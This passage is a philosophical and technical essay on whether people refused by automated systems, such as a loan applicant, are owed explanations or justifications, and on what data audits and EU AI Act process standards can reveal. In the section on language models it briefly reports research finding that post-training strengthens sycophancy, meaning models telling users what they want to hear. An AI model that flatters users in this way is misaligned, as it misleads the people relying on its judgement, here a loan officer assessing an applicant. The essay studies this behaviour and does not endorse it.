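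For Vredenburgh, a right has to protect a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that the interest in self-advocacy is weighty enough where some people have authority over others who can't realistically avoid them. A mortgage applicant can try a different bank, but if every bank uses a similar model, she still needs approval from one of them to buy a house. Vredenburgh counts private institutions that distribute goods of this importance as having such authority.

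On this account, explanation is still a means to an end, but the end is something the applicant does for herself. A lender that gives her no explanation can't make up for it by deciding more accurately on her behalf.

She would get mostly an account of the rules and the reasons for them, along with free help from experts and explanations of how the system treats people in general. The lender might tell applicants in advance that missed payments in the past two years count heavily, and why. That would help her plan before she applies, whereas a letter after the refusal would help only with her next application.

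This is harder with a neural network, which may contain no rule that anyone could state so briefly. "More missed payments lower the estimate" might hold on average but fail for people with her mix of debts and income. She could follow the published rule and gain nothing, so she would need an individual explanation too.

### Power and public reasons

Seth Lazar argued in 2024 that AI systems, such as a lender's, create new forms of power over people and strengthen old ones, and that such power must meet "standards of procedural legitimacy and proper authority" (quoted in Buijsman). Good results aren't enough, much as a benevolent dictator's good decisions don't make him a legitimate ruler. Lazar thinks that members of the political community must be able to tell whether someone is using power legitimately, which they can't do if the powerful are unable to explain their decisions. On this view,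 a letter to the applicant wouldn't be enough, because the lender would also have to explain how it decides, and by what right, to people who have never applied for a loan.

Jocelyn Maclure, in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021), derives a similar duty from John Rawls's idea that citizens should justify the exercise of public power with reasons others can accept. He wants the law to require organisations to explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's rights and opportunities. He accepts that human minds are opaque too, but notes that courts and agencies don't rely on one person's judgement alone. Their hearings, written reasons and appeals partly make up for individual bias. These safeguards can do little if no one can say what a model's decision is based on.

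Maclure argues that an explanation must justify a decision as well as truthfully state its cause. Suppose the lender discovers that people who charge their phones overnight repay more often, and refuses the applicant partly because she doesn't. Even if the lender told her this accurately, she would still have no reason for the refusal that she could be expected to accept.

Both arguments are easier to make against a government than against a bank. Strandburg quotes the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who thinks that exercising authority without giving reasons treats a person as "a mere object of the law". She grants that this has less force in the private sector, where customers don't usually have a say in the rules, but thinks the public still has an interest in the fairness of private systems that shape people's lives. Under both arguments, an office that cuts someone's disability benefit owes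 them reasons. Whether the lender does too depends on how closely access to credit resembles access to a public service, which reasonable people disagree about.

### Against a general right

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No Right to an Explanation* (2025) that there is no general right to an explanation. According to a summary by the research group MINT (2025), they accept that explanations are sometimes important, but argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

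The applicant's case supports some of these objections. She needs only a copy of her file to find an old debt, and, as Kroll argued, letters can't reveal a gap between men and women. But neither point helps her when the data are accurate and she objects to the weight the lender put on two missed payments. At most, then, the objections show that the right to an explanation should be narrower.

Other critics accept Vredenburgh's interest in self-advocacy but doubt that it can support a right to an explanation. An explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. Giving such an explanation is easy when an organisation can fix its criteria in advance, as with a points table, but much harder when it has to discover what matters as it goes along. A university that hires only on criteria every rejected candidate could verify may pass over the most promising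 researcher, and a lender that uses only checkable reasons may have to ignore patterns that predict repayment. The lender's decisions would then be less accurate, and other borrowers would bear some of the burden.

Leben mentions two further drawbacks of giving explanations. Companies want to keep their models secret, and applicants who know what raises their scores may do it just for that reason. How serious the second problem is depends on what applicants do. The lender has little to complain about if they pay off their debts. But if they open a particular kind of account that happened to go with good repayment, having one will soon stop being a useful sign that someone will repay.

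### Models people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that organisations often don't have to accept this trade-off. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a lender should start with a model people can understand. Post hoc explanations of a complex model can't be right in every case, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. The applicant couldn't tell whether the explanation was wrong in her case.

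Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. It can use more than 130 pieces of information, but a few short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well. Rudin thinks simple models often match complex ones when the data are a table of meaningful entries, as our lender's are. She would not allow an opaque model for high-stakes decisions where a readable one performs equally well.

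Buijsman cites several studies that also failed to find a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The readable pneumonia model was less accurate than the network, though, so a lender can't assume that a readable model will be as accurate as an opaque one. It has to build both and compare them. If they do equally well, the lender would seem to have no excuse for using the opaque one. With the readable one, the applicant could check her own points, and the loan officer could see exactly how many she lost for the missed payments. The table might still be unfair, for instance by taking off points for her postcode, but she could see that and object.

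Rudin's argument is harder to apply to text and images. A model receives a photograph as millions of numbers for the brightness and colour of tiny dots. No single dot means anything on its own, so a short rule about dots would be useless, and deep networks do far better. It is similarly hard to write short rules about the words in a letter, because their meaning depends on the words around them. Rudin and her colleagues have built image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, which a person can look at, but the applicant still couldn't check the result by redoing a sum on paper.

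With such data, a post hoc explanation may be the best available, and it can be useful. Strandburg describes a model that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of nearly all its wolf pictures. Once people saw explanations of its results, almost all realised that snow was a factor.

A lender that wanted to use bank statements or letters could also have an opaque model pick out facts from them, such as a late rent payment in March, and use a points table to make the decision. The applicant could check the facts against her own records and the points against the table. But the lender would lose any pattern that nobody had thought to name in advance, and finding such patterns may have been its reason for using the documents.

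## The case for justifying decisions instead of explaining the machine

The lender might have a good reason to refuse the applicant even if nobody knows why its model gave her 83%. Some writers think the lender owes her this justification, and that explaining how the model works is mostly irrelevant. They disagree about whether the lender must justify this refusal, its general rule or the choices it made in building the model, and about who should hear the justification.

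### What moved the judge and what supports the ruling

Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, called for "justifiable AI", whose decisions someone can defend under a society's rules and norms. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, develop a similar idea in much more detail. They start from a distinction in the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they moved anyone. For example, John suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease, and he gives blood because he knows the donation service will test it and tell him the result. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting other patients at risk.

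Babic and colleagues think post hoc explanations fail in their aim of giving something like a motivating reason for a model's result, because the usual methods build a simpler model around one person's case and then describe the simpler model. Like Rudin, they favour interpretable models where practical. For opaque models, they want people to justify decisions with normative reasons instead.

They compare this to an appeal court. In many appeals in the US federal courts, the judge accepts the facts as the trial court found them and looks for legal errors. She may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police. She still upholds his decision if the reasons in his written opinion are sound. She doesn't try to work out what moved him, which he may not know himself.

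The comparison between the trial judge and the lender's model is weaker than it looks, because the judge had to write his reasons down and people can hold him to them in his next case. The model produces no reasons, so someone at the lender has to write them after seeing the result and can pick whichever ones fit. Babic and colleagues accept justifications written afterwards, since a justification doesn't claim to report what caused the decision. But they concede that an appeal judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. So causes matter if they are bad enough, and an appeal judge who never asks about them will learn of a bribe only if someone else finds it.

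### Tom's place in the kidney queue

Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, a patient who needs a kidney. An algorithm has put him low in the queue for scarce kidneys, and he demands to know why. They think a person should answer him with moral reasoning. That person would consider how badly Tom needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery and how many good years he would gain compared with other patients. Society may also hold that his race or religion must not affect the decision, whatever the consequences.

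They then take an extreme case in which 50 of the 100 patients are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health, and the other 50 are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The algorithm gives the first 50 places to the white patients, and Tom, who is Black, comes 57th. It is hard to see how anyone could justify this. Yet if coin flips had set the order, someone could argue that the result was acceptable because the process was neutral. They think a lottery would usually be the wrong way to allocate kidneys, and they leave open whether a justification should rest on the process, the outcome or both.

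They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it, and that what matters to people like Tom is "a right to a justification". They extend this to hiring and loans, but they wouldn't require a justification for every automated decision. Nobody needs one for each high-speed financial trade, but a patient refused scarce treatment probably does. In cases between these, people might have to apply for one.

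Our applicant would get a statement from a person, who might say that the lender sets its cut-off at 90% because defaults harm borrowers as well as the lender, that her debts and recent missed payments make caution reasonable, and that women do no worse than men with similar finances. She could dispute any of this, but she still couldn't learn whether the missed payments affected her 83%, or whether she would pass once they were no longer recent.

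### The red sports car

The lender can sometimes justify a refusal without knowing which facts produced it. If an applicant has no income and has defaulted on her last five loans, the lender would refuse her under any sensible rule, so it hardly matters which rule the model has learned.

Our applicant's case is less clear. Some sensible rules would approve a person with moderate debts and two missed payments and others wouldn't, so the lender can find respectable reasons for either result. Suppose the model marked her down for her postcode and approved a man with the same debts and missed payments who lives across the river. A letter citing her missed payments would contain nothing false, and missed payments are a good reason for caution, but the lender didn't count the man's against him.

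Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for organ queues that weighs all the right factors, except that it cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding doesn't guarantee trust, because anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less. This is true, but that person would have good reason to trust it less, and would have found the reason by learning the rule. If the algorithm had been opaque, the owner of a red sports car might have received a thoughtful letter about his age and health and accepted it. The ban on using race raises the same difficulty, because nobody can check that an algorithm follows it without some idea of which factors the algorithm uses.

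In another of their examples, a hospital decides during a flu outbreak to treat the sickest patients first, and later finds that it is four times as likely to refuse a Black patient as a white one. The hospital can still defend its rule if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be able to if its tests tend to miss illness in Black patients. It can't tell whether its justification is good until it knows which of these is true.

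They could reply that none of this requires examining the machine's internal workings. A tester could resubmit a patient's file with a different car and find the penalty from the outputs alone, if she thought to vary the car. This is a good reply, and their argument still works against demands for a step-by-step account. But the tester would then have a counterfactual explanation, and justifying a borderline decision seems to require at least that.

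### Robbins and the catch

Babic and colleagues describe their view as a way of carrying out a proposal in Robbins's *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019). Robbins thinks it is a mistake to require that AI be explainable, just as it would be to require this of children. He wants an explanation if his daughter hits her brother, but he accepts "I don't know" if she suddenly starts dancing. For Robbins, the need for an explanation depends on the harm a decision could cause, regardless of who or what makes it.

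On this view, a bank may use an opaque model to flag a card payment as possible fraud, because the customer then says whether she made it. Robbins also accepts a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and when it misses a case, the caller is usually no worse off than without it. Refusing a loan does require an explanation, so he would let lenders automate that decision only with rules that people have written.

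He supports Babic and colleagues less than they suggest, because he wants to know which considerations contributed to the result. A chess player might choose the best move available only because it makes the board look balanced, and nobody should then take his advice on the next move. Similarly, an algorithm might label someone dangerous because of his race and turn out to be right about him, but a judge would still need to know that the algorithm relied on race in order to reject its advice.

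The catch in Robbins's title concerns models that produce explanations for their decisions. Suppose a lender used such a model, and its explanation showed that it refused a man a loan because he was short and lived in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. A reviewer would reject the decision because she knows those reasons are unacceptable. But Robbins argues that if people already know which reasons are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

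Babic and colleagues answer that people can know which factors are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and admissions test scores, and use machine learning to find the combination that best identifies talented students. This seems right, and it fits lending well. Most people would agree that missed payments are relevant, but few could say how many points a lender should deduct for two of them. A reviewer can also recognise a bad reason that she would never have thought to list.

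Still, the reply gives little support for using opaque models in particular. A lender that has settled on a short list of factors can often have a program learn the weights for a points table instead. The reply also doesn't resolve our applicant's complaint, because she accepts that missed payments are relevant and objects to how much hers counted.

Under Robbins's proposal, the lender would decide the applicant's case by a written rule and could always identify which part she failed, though it might not tell her. He thinks explanations are mainly for the person using the system, because an applicant who hears that her debts are too high for her income can't judge whether they are high enough to justify a refusal. He accepts that she should sometimes get an explanation so that she can contest a mistake or see what to change. Even then, she would learn what the limit is but not whether it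 is reasonable.

### Answering to a regulator

If applicants can't judge the line, perhaps the lender should defend it to someone who can. Gillis and Simons (2019) argue for this in *Explanation < Justification*. They hold that an institution is accountable when it must justify its choices to someone with the power to oversee and punish it.

They illustrate the wrong sort of explanation with a crash that leaves you paralysed after a wheel comes off your car. The investigator's report describes the forces on the wheel stud and what happened to the molecules in the driver's side of the car. It may all be true, but you wanted to know why the wheel came off when Ford had serviced the car a month earlier.

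They fear that companies might even welcome demands for this kind of explanation. Suppose Facebook let its users change their details and see how their News Feed responded. A user might work out that he sees certain posts because he is a white man in Wisconsin who likes cats. He still wouldn't know why Facebook ranks posts by engagement, and he might feel that he no longer needed to ask.

Gillis and Simons would have a regulator question our lender instead. The regulator would ask why the lender predicts repayment, what it counts as repaid, who labelled the old loans and whether anyone considered using different ones. It would also ask why the lender included postcodes and how loan officers combine the estimate with their own judgement. The lender would have to give reasons for each answer. Bryson and Kroll want much of this on record too. But a lender could pass a narrow process audit by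 following every agreed practice in pursuit of a bad goal, whereas Gillis and Simons want someone to challenge the goal.

A regulator could also spot the gaps between groups that Kroll argued letters to applicants would miss. But good answers to all these questions wouldn't guarantee a good model because, as Strandburg pointed out, nobody can read an opaque model's rule and check it for flaws.

The applicant might benefit if the regulator made the lender drop postcodes, but she wouldn't find out why it had refused her. A regulator looking at totals would also never hear about her stay in hospital.

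### Publishing the design

The lender could also defend its choices in public. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) argues that organisations should publish a system's goal, how they turned that goal into something a computer can measure, and how well the system achieves it. The paper also argues that they should announce any changes to the system and prove that they apply the same one to everyone.

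Loi and colleagues give the example of a stadium that wants to use face recognition to keep terrorists out. People may dispute the system's design even if they accept that goal. The seller might have trained the system to treat letting in one terrorist as being as bad as turning away one innocent fan, and might have defined fairness as equal error rates across racial and gender groups. Once these choices are public, security experts can object that missing a terrorist is far worse, and ethicists can object to the definition of fairness. Loi and colleagues don't expect the first justification to be correct, but they want people to be able to argue about it and get it revised.

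Publication would also show how our lender weighs defaults against repaid loans. Of every ten applicants with a true 90% chance of repaying, about nine repay and one defaults. If the lender sets its cut-off at 90% because lending stops being worthwhile below that point, it must think that one default costs as much as it earns from nine good loans. The applicant could ask whether that is true. She could also work out that, if the model's estimates are accurate, about five in six people with her score would have repaid.

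Loi and colleagues accept that a fair system will refuse many such people. Perfect prediction is impossible, partly because people have free will, and better prediction may cost too much or invade people's privacy. Borrowing from Rawls, they argue that if the design is justified and the lender applies it consistently, every resulting decision is justified, including the mistaken ones. They imagine an applicant who accepts all this and asks, "why can't you make an exception for me?" In reply, they describe a hospital that allocates scarce treatment at random, where the head physician's son needs treatment. Making an exception for him alone would be arbitrary, and if everyone who wanted an exception got one, the system would no longer work.

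This is a good answer to someone who simply wants the loan. Our applicant has a better case, because she missed her payments while in hospital. The lender could make an exception for her and everyone else in that position and still refuse most of the people it refuses now. It has treated her like everyone else with two missed payments, but she is asking whether her case is like theirs.

She would have a public document to dispute, which is more than Gillis and Simons offer her, but it would contain nothing about her own file. Buijsman makes this objection, saying that such transparency helps people challenge a system as a whole but leaves individual decisions difficult to challenge.

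### Keeping the model out of the refusal

Buijsman would rather change the model's role so that a person can explain the final decision without mentioning the model. He describes a health insurer whose system scores claims. The insurer automatically pays claims with high scores and checks a sample to keep the system accurate. An employee examines the lower-scoring claims without AI and pays many of them, so someone at the insurer can explain every rejection.

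In medicine, he cites a system that suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, who can explain it using the test results. He also cites a breast cancer screening trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally look at each scan. In the trial, one radiologist and an AI system assessed each scan independently, and if either flagged it, the patient went for more tests. This detected cancer better and took less of the radiologists' time. The AI could send a healthy woman for tests she didn't need, but it couldn't diagnose her.

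Our lender could approve everyone above 90% automatically and pass the other files to a loan officer who never sees the estimate. The applicant would then get reasons from the person who refused her, and she could tell him about the hospital. Of these proposals, this one comes closest to giving her what she wants, but it is expensive if the model approves few people, and the officer's stated reasons may not be his real ones.

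An explanation of the officer's refusals can also leave out the model's part in them. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, all of whom would repay. The model approves 900 of the men and 700 of the women, and the officer decides the rest. He treats men and women alike but wrongly refuses one in ten of the people he sees, so he refuses 10 men and 30 women. He could honestly explain each woman's refusal without mentioning the model, although the model is the reason he refuses three times as many women as men. Buijsman thinks the insurer can justify its automatic approvals by their reliability, since nobody needs to contest an approval. But a woman whom the officer refuses may well want to contest other people's approvals, and she wouldn't learn from him why the model didn't approve her.

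## What an audit of the training data can show

Suppose the regulator sends an auditor to look at the lender's data, and the lender hands over its records of 10,000 old loans.

### Where the records came from

An auditor might start with how the lender obtained the records and whether the borrowers agreed to this use of them. These questions matter, but answering them does little to show whether the model treats people equally. A model trained with every past borrower's written consent could still underrate women, while one trained on records copied from a leaked database could treat men and women alike, even though the copying wrongs the people in the database.

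Good coverage also does not make up for bad collection. Chasalow and Levy (2021) point out in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that people in a representative dataset may have no control over its use and get no benefit from it. A company that finds it has too few records from a poor neighbourhood has a reason to watch that neighbourhood more closely. In 2019 some researchers held a workshop, "Please Don't Include Us", on such worries.

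Open data has the practical advantage that outsiders can check it. Few people can inspect a private lender's loans or the training data of the best-known language models.

### Representative of what?

People often ask for representative data as if everyone agreed on what that means. In the 1920s Helen and Robert Lynd chose Muncie, Indiana, for a famous study of American life because they wanted a city "as representative as possible", but they then left its Black residents out of their results. Chasalow and Levy use the case to show how much undeserved authority a study can gain from being called representative.

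Data are commonly called representative when each group's share of the data matches its share of some population. The term can also mean that the data contain enough of each group to learn from, which matching shares don't guarantee. If recent immigrants make up 2% of applicants and 2% of a lender's 10,000 past loans, the shares match, but the lender has only 200 loans to recent immigrants. If one in ten of those defaulted, the model has only 20 defaults to learn from in this group. An auditor who cares about accuracy would want the lender to collect more data on recent immigrants than their 2% share.

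Adding records to the training data helps only where the model lacked examples. Face-detection software has performed poorly on Black faces, and Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, think its developers probably trained it largely on white ones. The obvious remedy is to add pictures of Black people. But if a lender's staff recorded immigrants' late payments as defaults, another thousand loans recorded the same way would reinforce the wrong pattern in the model.

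The auditor also has to decide which population the loans should match. The whole adult population includes many people who will never apply, so applicants are a better choice. But applicants change over time, so loans made in a boom may poorly represent the people who apply in a recession.

Even training data that perfectly matched today's applicants might not satisfy everyone. In the 1880s American life insurers charged Black customers the usual price for two-thirds of the usual benefit, and defended this with census figures showing that Black Americans died younger. As Chasalow and Levy recount, activists replied that death rates need not stay the same now that slavery had ended. They also argued that Black customers had a right to equal terms, whatever the figures showed. Better data could answer the first argument, which is about evidence, but not the second.

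A lender faces the same problem. Kusner and Loftus note that disabled people find it harder to repay loans when employers discriminate against them. The lender's records of the resulting defaults might all be correct. An auditor can point out that discrimination contributed to these defaults, but someone else has to decide whether the lender may pass the disadvantage on to disabled applicants.

### The people the lender refused

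A lender's loan records can't fully represent its applicants, because they leave out everyone the lender refused. Say 1,000 self-employed people applied in past years. The loan officers approved the 100 who could show large savings, but nobody entered the savings in the records. Of those 100, 95 repaid. Of the 900 people refused, 600 would have repaid. So about 70% of self-employed applicants were good risks, but the repayment rate in the records is 95%, and a model trained on those records will approve many people who can't repay.

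If a lender's loan officers refused everyone from one neighbourhood, its records contain no repaid loans from there. A lender that fills this gap by marking refused applicants as defaulters will teach its model to copy the officers' decisions, including their prejudices.

An auditor can easily compare applications with loans to see how many people in each group were refused, but the lender's own files can't tell her whether those people would have repaid. The lender could find out whether they repaid someone else, if anyone else lent to them. Otherwise it would have to approve a random selection of the applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay.

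### Choosing what to predict

Next the auditor checks whether the entries measure what they seem to. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a model for strokes that used colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injuries as predictors. None of these has much to do with strokes, but they identify people who see doctors often, so the model may work less well for people who don't.

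The label needs the same check, and a mistake there does more damage because it is what the model is trained to predict. Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill. For each point on an illness scale, patients in group A get $700 of care a year, perhaps because they live far from a clinic, and patients in group B get $1,000. A hospital offers extra help to anyone whose predicted yearly cost reaches $7,000, and its model predicts cost perfectly. Patients in group B qualify at 7 points, but patients in group A don't qualify until 10. Someone in group A with 9 points gets no extra help, while a healthier person in group B does.

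The hospital could have complete, accurate records on equal numbers of patients from both groups, and a test of the model's cost predictions would find no errors for either group. The unfairness comes entirely from using cost as a proxy for illness.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a similar case in American hospitals, involving a commercial program that helped choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The program used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict what their care would cost the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

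The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their later costs and their medical records. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including trouble getting to a clinic and prejudice among doctors.

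The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5% in a simulation that swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until those at the margin were equally ill. The change was smaller in models trained on the hospital's records. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model was trained to predict total cost, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict chronic conditions. Doctors corrected little of the original bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

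The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the fault. It counted 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company on a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

This is good evidence for the view that audits suffice. Nobody had to trace the program's arithmetic or explain any patient's score, and a new label removed most of the bias. But someone first had to question the old label. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used programs, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, and an auditor who used the same standard would have passed it. The researchers also had diagnoses and blood tests to compare with the costs, whereas there is no comparable measure of creditworthiness.

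Our lender's label could have a similar fault. If it counts anyone who was ever 60 days late as a failure, it will include borrowers who fell ill, missed two payments and later repaid in full. The model would then learn to rate people like them as bad risks, and the refused applicant, who missed two payments while in hospital, would have good reason to object.

Later work has tried to make this check routine. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question on whether what a model predicts is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a statistical method on the same cost problem and reports that 1,024 patients were enough to pick the least biased label. The method can only choose among labels that somebody has thought of and recorded. *Risk scores,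 label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine how the choice of facts about patients matters when the label is biased. Extra facts usually help a model, but if the label is cost, they may only help it find people who get less care than they need.

### Deleting race or sex

A lender accused of discrimination may reply that its model never sees an applicant's race. The hospital program never saw it either.

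Deleting race wouldn't have helped there, because the bias came from the label. It also often fails because other data can reveal race. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that an address often makes it easy to predict someone's race. Say 90% of applicants north of a river belong to a minority and 10% of those south of it do. If staff used to record minority borrowers' late payments as defaults, the records will show more defaults in the north. A model without race will then give northern applicants lower scores, including the few who are white. If the lender deletes the postcode as well, the model may get much the same information from the branch where people applied or the school they went to. Kusner and Loftus think this can leave a hard choice between deleting everything and keeping biased data.

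An auditor can look for proxies for race by training a second program to predict race from the remaining entries. If it predicts well, the lender's model could be using race indirectly. But income would also help the second program, and few people would want a lender to ignore income. The auditor also needs to know the borrowers' race to run the test, so any discrimination is harder to find if the lender never recorded race.

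Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, ran a test of this kind on photographs. In one collection, people had labelled the objects in each picture. A program given only these labels correctly predicted whether the picture showed a man or a woman 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then discarded pictures until each object appeared about equally often with men and with women, which lowered the program's accuracy to 53%. But when they trained a model to recognise objects in the balanced pictures, another program could predict the person's gender from the model's outputs with 63% accuracy. In a second collection, which showed actions such as cooking, the figures after balancing were 54% from the labels and 75% from the outputs.

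Once the researchers had adjusted for the models' accuracy, the gap between labels and outputs was about as large after balancing the data by gender as before. They suspect that the models relied on things nobody had labelled. A collection of images might show equal numbers of men and women cooking, but if children often appear in cooking scenes and more often appear with women, a model may treat a child as a sign of cooking and so associate cooking with women.

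I would discount the size of the gap somewhat, because the program that guessed from the model's outputs had detailed scores, while the one that guessed from the labels had only a yes or no for each object. A model whose outputs reveal gender also doesn't necessarily treat women worse. The result still counts against a lender that offers equal numbers of men and women with equal repayment rates as proof that its model can't discriminate. Discarding records to balance the data can also make a model less accurate. In the object collection, it left about a quarter of the pictures, and the model became noticeably worse at recognising objects.

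### What the table leaves out

The auditor can't learn all of this from a table of 10,000 loans. No column records what staff meant by "repaid" or who is missing. A datasheet should provide this information, and the EU's data-governance rules cover many of the same points. But the people who write a datasheet can warn only about faults they know of. A datasheet for the hospital program could have accurately described the label as next year's cost. A sceptical reader might have noticed the problem with that label, but others would have missed it.

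### Language models

The lender might also use a language model, for instance to summarise applicants' letters. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web (pre-training), then train it to follow instructions and give better answers (post-training). Auditing the pre-training text is worthwhile only if its contents predict the model's biases, and recent work suggests they partly do.

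The clearest measurement comes from image models. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used programs to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of about 200 million people in a public collection of captioned pictures. For more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor", it compared how often pictures captioned with the word showed women and how strongly image models linked the word with women. The share of women in the pictures accounted for 60–70% of the differences between words in the models' gender bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the relevant pictures showed people who weren't white, a shortage that also makes it harder for models to learn about them.

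In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the output of the language model OLMo with its training data, which are public. In those data, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. After pre-training, women appeared slightly less often in the model's output than in the data. Post-training raised women's share, but the model still linked women with stereotypically female jobs.

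*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link. The more often the words of a stereotype occurred together in the training text, the more a model tended to prefer the stereotyped version of a sentence. This link appeared very early in training and lasted. But changing the mix of text had erratic effects. Models trained on one of two collections alone preferred the stereotype 61% or 62% of the time, depending on the collection, while a model trained on a three-to-one mixture did so 63.5% of the time. Ten models that differed only in the random numbers used in training scored within 4 points of each other overall, but up to 19 points apart on stereotypes about physical appearance. Some categories in these tests have fewer than 100 examples, so a few changed answers can change a score considerably.

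An auditor who read only the pre-training text could also miss biases that appear later in training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, along with similar habits. Models almost never did this after pre-training alone, and post-training made the internal pattern behind it three to five times stronger. These biases could matter if a loan officer asks a model whether it agrees with his low opinion of an applicant, even though they aren't biases against a group.

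The text studies used fairly small models and measured stereotypes rather than loan decisions, so they are only a rough guide to what a lender would find. Most lenders couldn't repeat them anyway. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, and training data were among the things they disclosed least. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though some of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download their models but averaged only 30, so releasing a model doesn't guarantee openness about its data.

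Companies that train models could do more to audit their data. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search web text for mentions of protected groups and judge how favourably the text describes them. A lender that buys a finished model can usually audit only the training examples it adds.

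### If the auditor finds nothing wrong

Our lender might pass every check: it obtained its loan records lawfully, has enough from each group, recorded them correctly, can defend its label and has sampled people it would normally refuse. The auditor can conclude that the lender has avoided several known causes of unfairness, but still doesn't know what the model learned. The lender could train ten models on the same clean records and find that one scores the applicant at 83% and another at 91%, which would get her the loan.

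The auditor can learn more from finding a fault in the training data than from finding none. If the data labels people as defaulters when they fell ill and later repaid, she has good reason to expect unfair refusals before anyone runs the model. She can also tell the lender what to change without knowing how the model reached any of its decisions.

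## What compliance with build standards can show

Even if the lender's loan records have no faults, its staff may have been careless in developing the model. They might have skipped the tests on women's applications, or launched the model before anyone approved it. A process audit is meant to catch such failures. The auditor relies on project files and staff interviews, and doesn't need to run the model.

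Bryson thinks companies should answer for their AI systems mainly through audits like this, and the EU has built much of its AI Act around the same idea. The Act covers our lender because it classes credit scoring that can deny people a loan as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

### From a legal duty to a signature

The Act regulates AI much as the EU regulates lifts and toys. The provider, meaning the company that builds the system or has it built, must show that the system meets essential requirements before anyone uses it. A company that only uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties. Our lender built its own model, so it is both provider and deployer.

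Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and to take "appropriate measures" against any they find, as Mittelstadt (2024) explains in *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias*, a guide for the public bodies that enforce equality law. The data should also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The Act lets providers use some sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, which partly solves the problem of lenders that never recorded race.

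Article 17 requires a quality management system, which is a written account of who does what, in which order, and what evidence they keep. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard based on this article. The October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286*, illustrates how an aim like "don't discriminate against women" is turned into written procedures and records.

The lender's top managers first make someone responsible for risks to fundamental rights and specify which role must approve the measures against them. The team then turns the legal duty into a requirement it can check, which might be "Among applicants with similar finances, approval rates for men and women will differ by no more than 5 percentage points." Someone reviews and approves this requirement before launch. The team also writes a test plan, which must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and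 verifiable measures" for deciding whether the system has passed. It runs the tests, records the results and corrects what failed. It has to repeat some of this work after launch, but the lender itself decides how often.

An auditor with these files might find that the team never compared men with women, or compared them only after launch. She might find a measured gap of 8 points and a manager's signature approving the model anyway. She can also see whether the team raised its limit from 5 points to 10 after seeing the result, provided it kept the earlier version. But she can't tell from the files whether 5 points was a reasonable limit.

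The auditor may also work for the lender. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which reproduces the opening pages of the same draft, counts a company's check on itself as an audit. It also defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, so a "high-quality" system is one that meets the Act's requirements.

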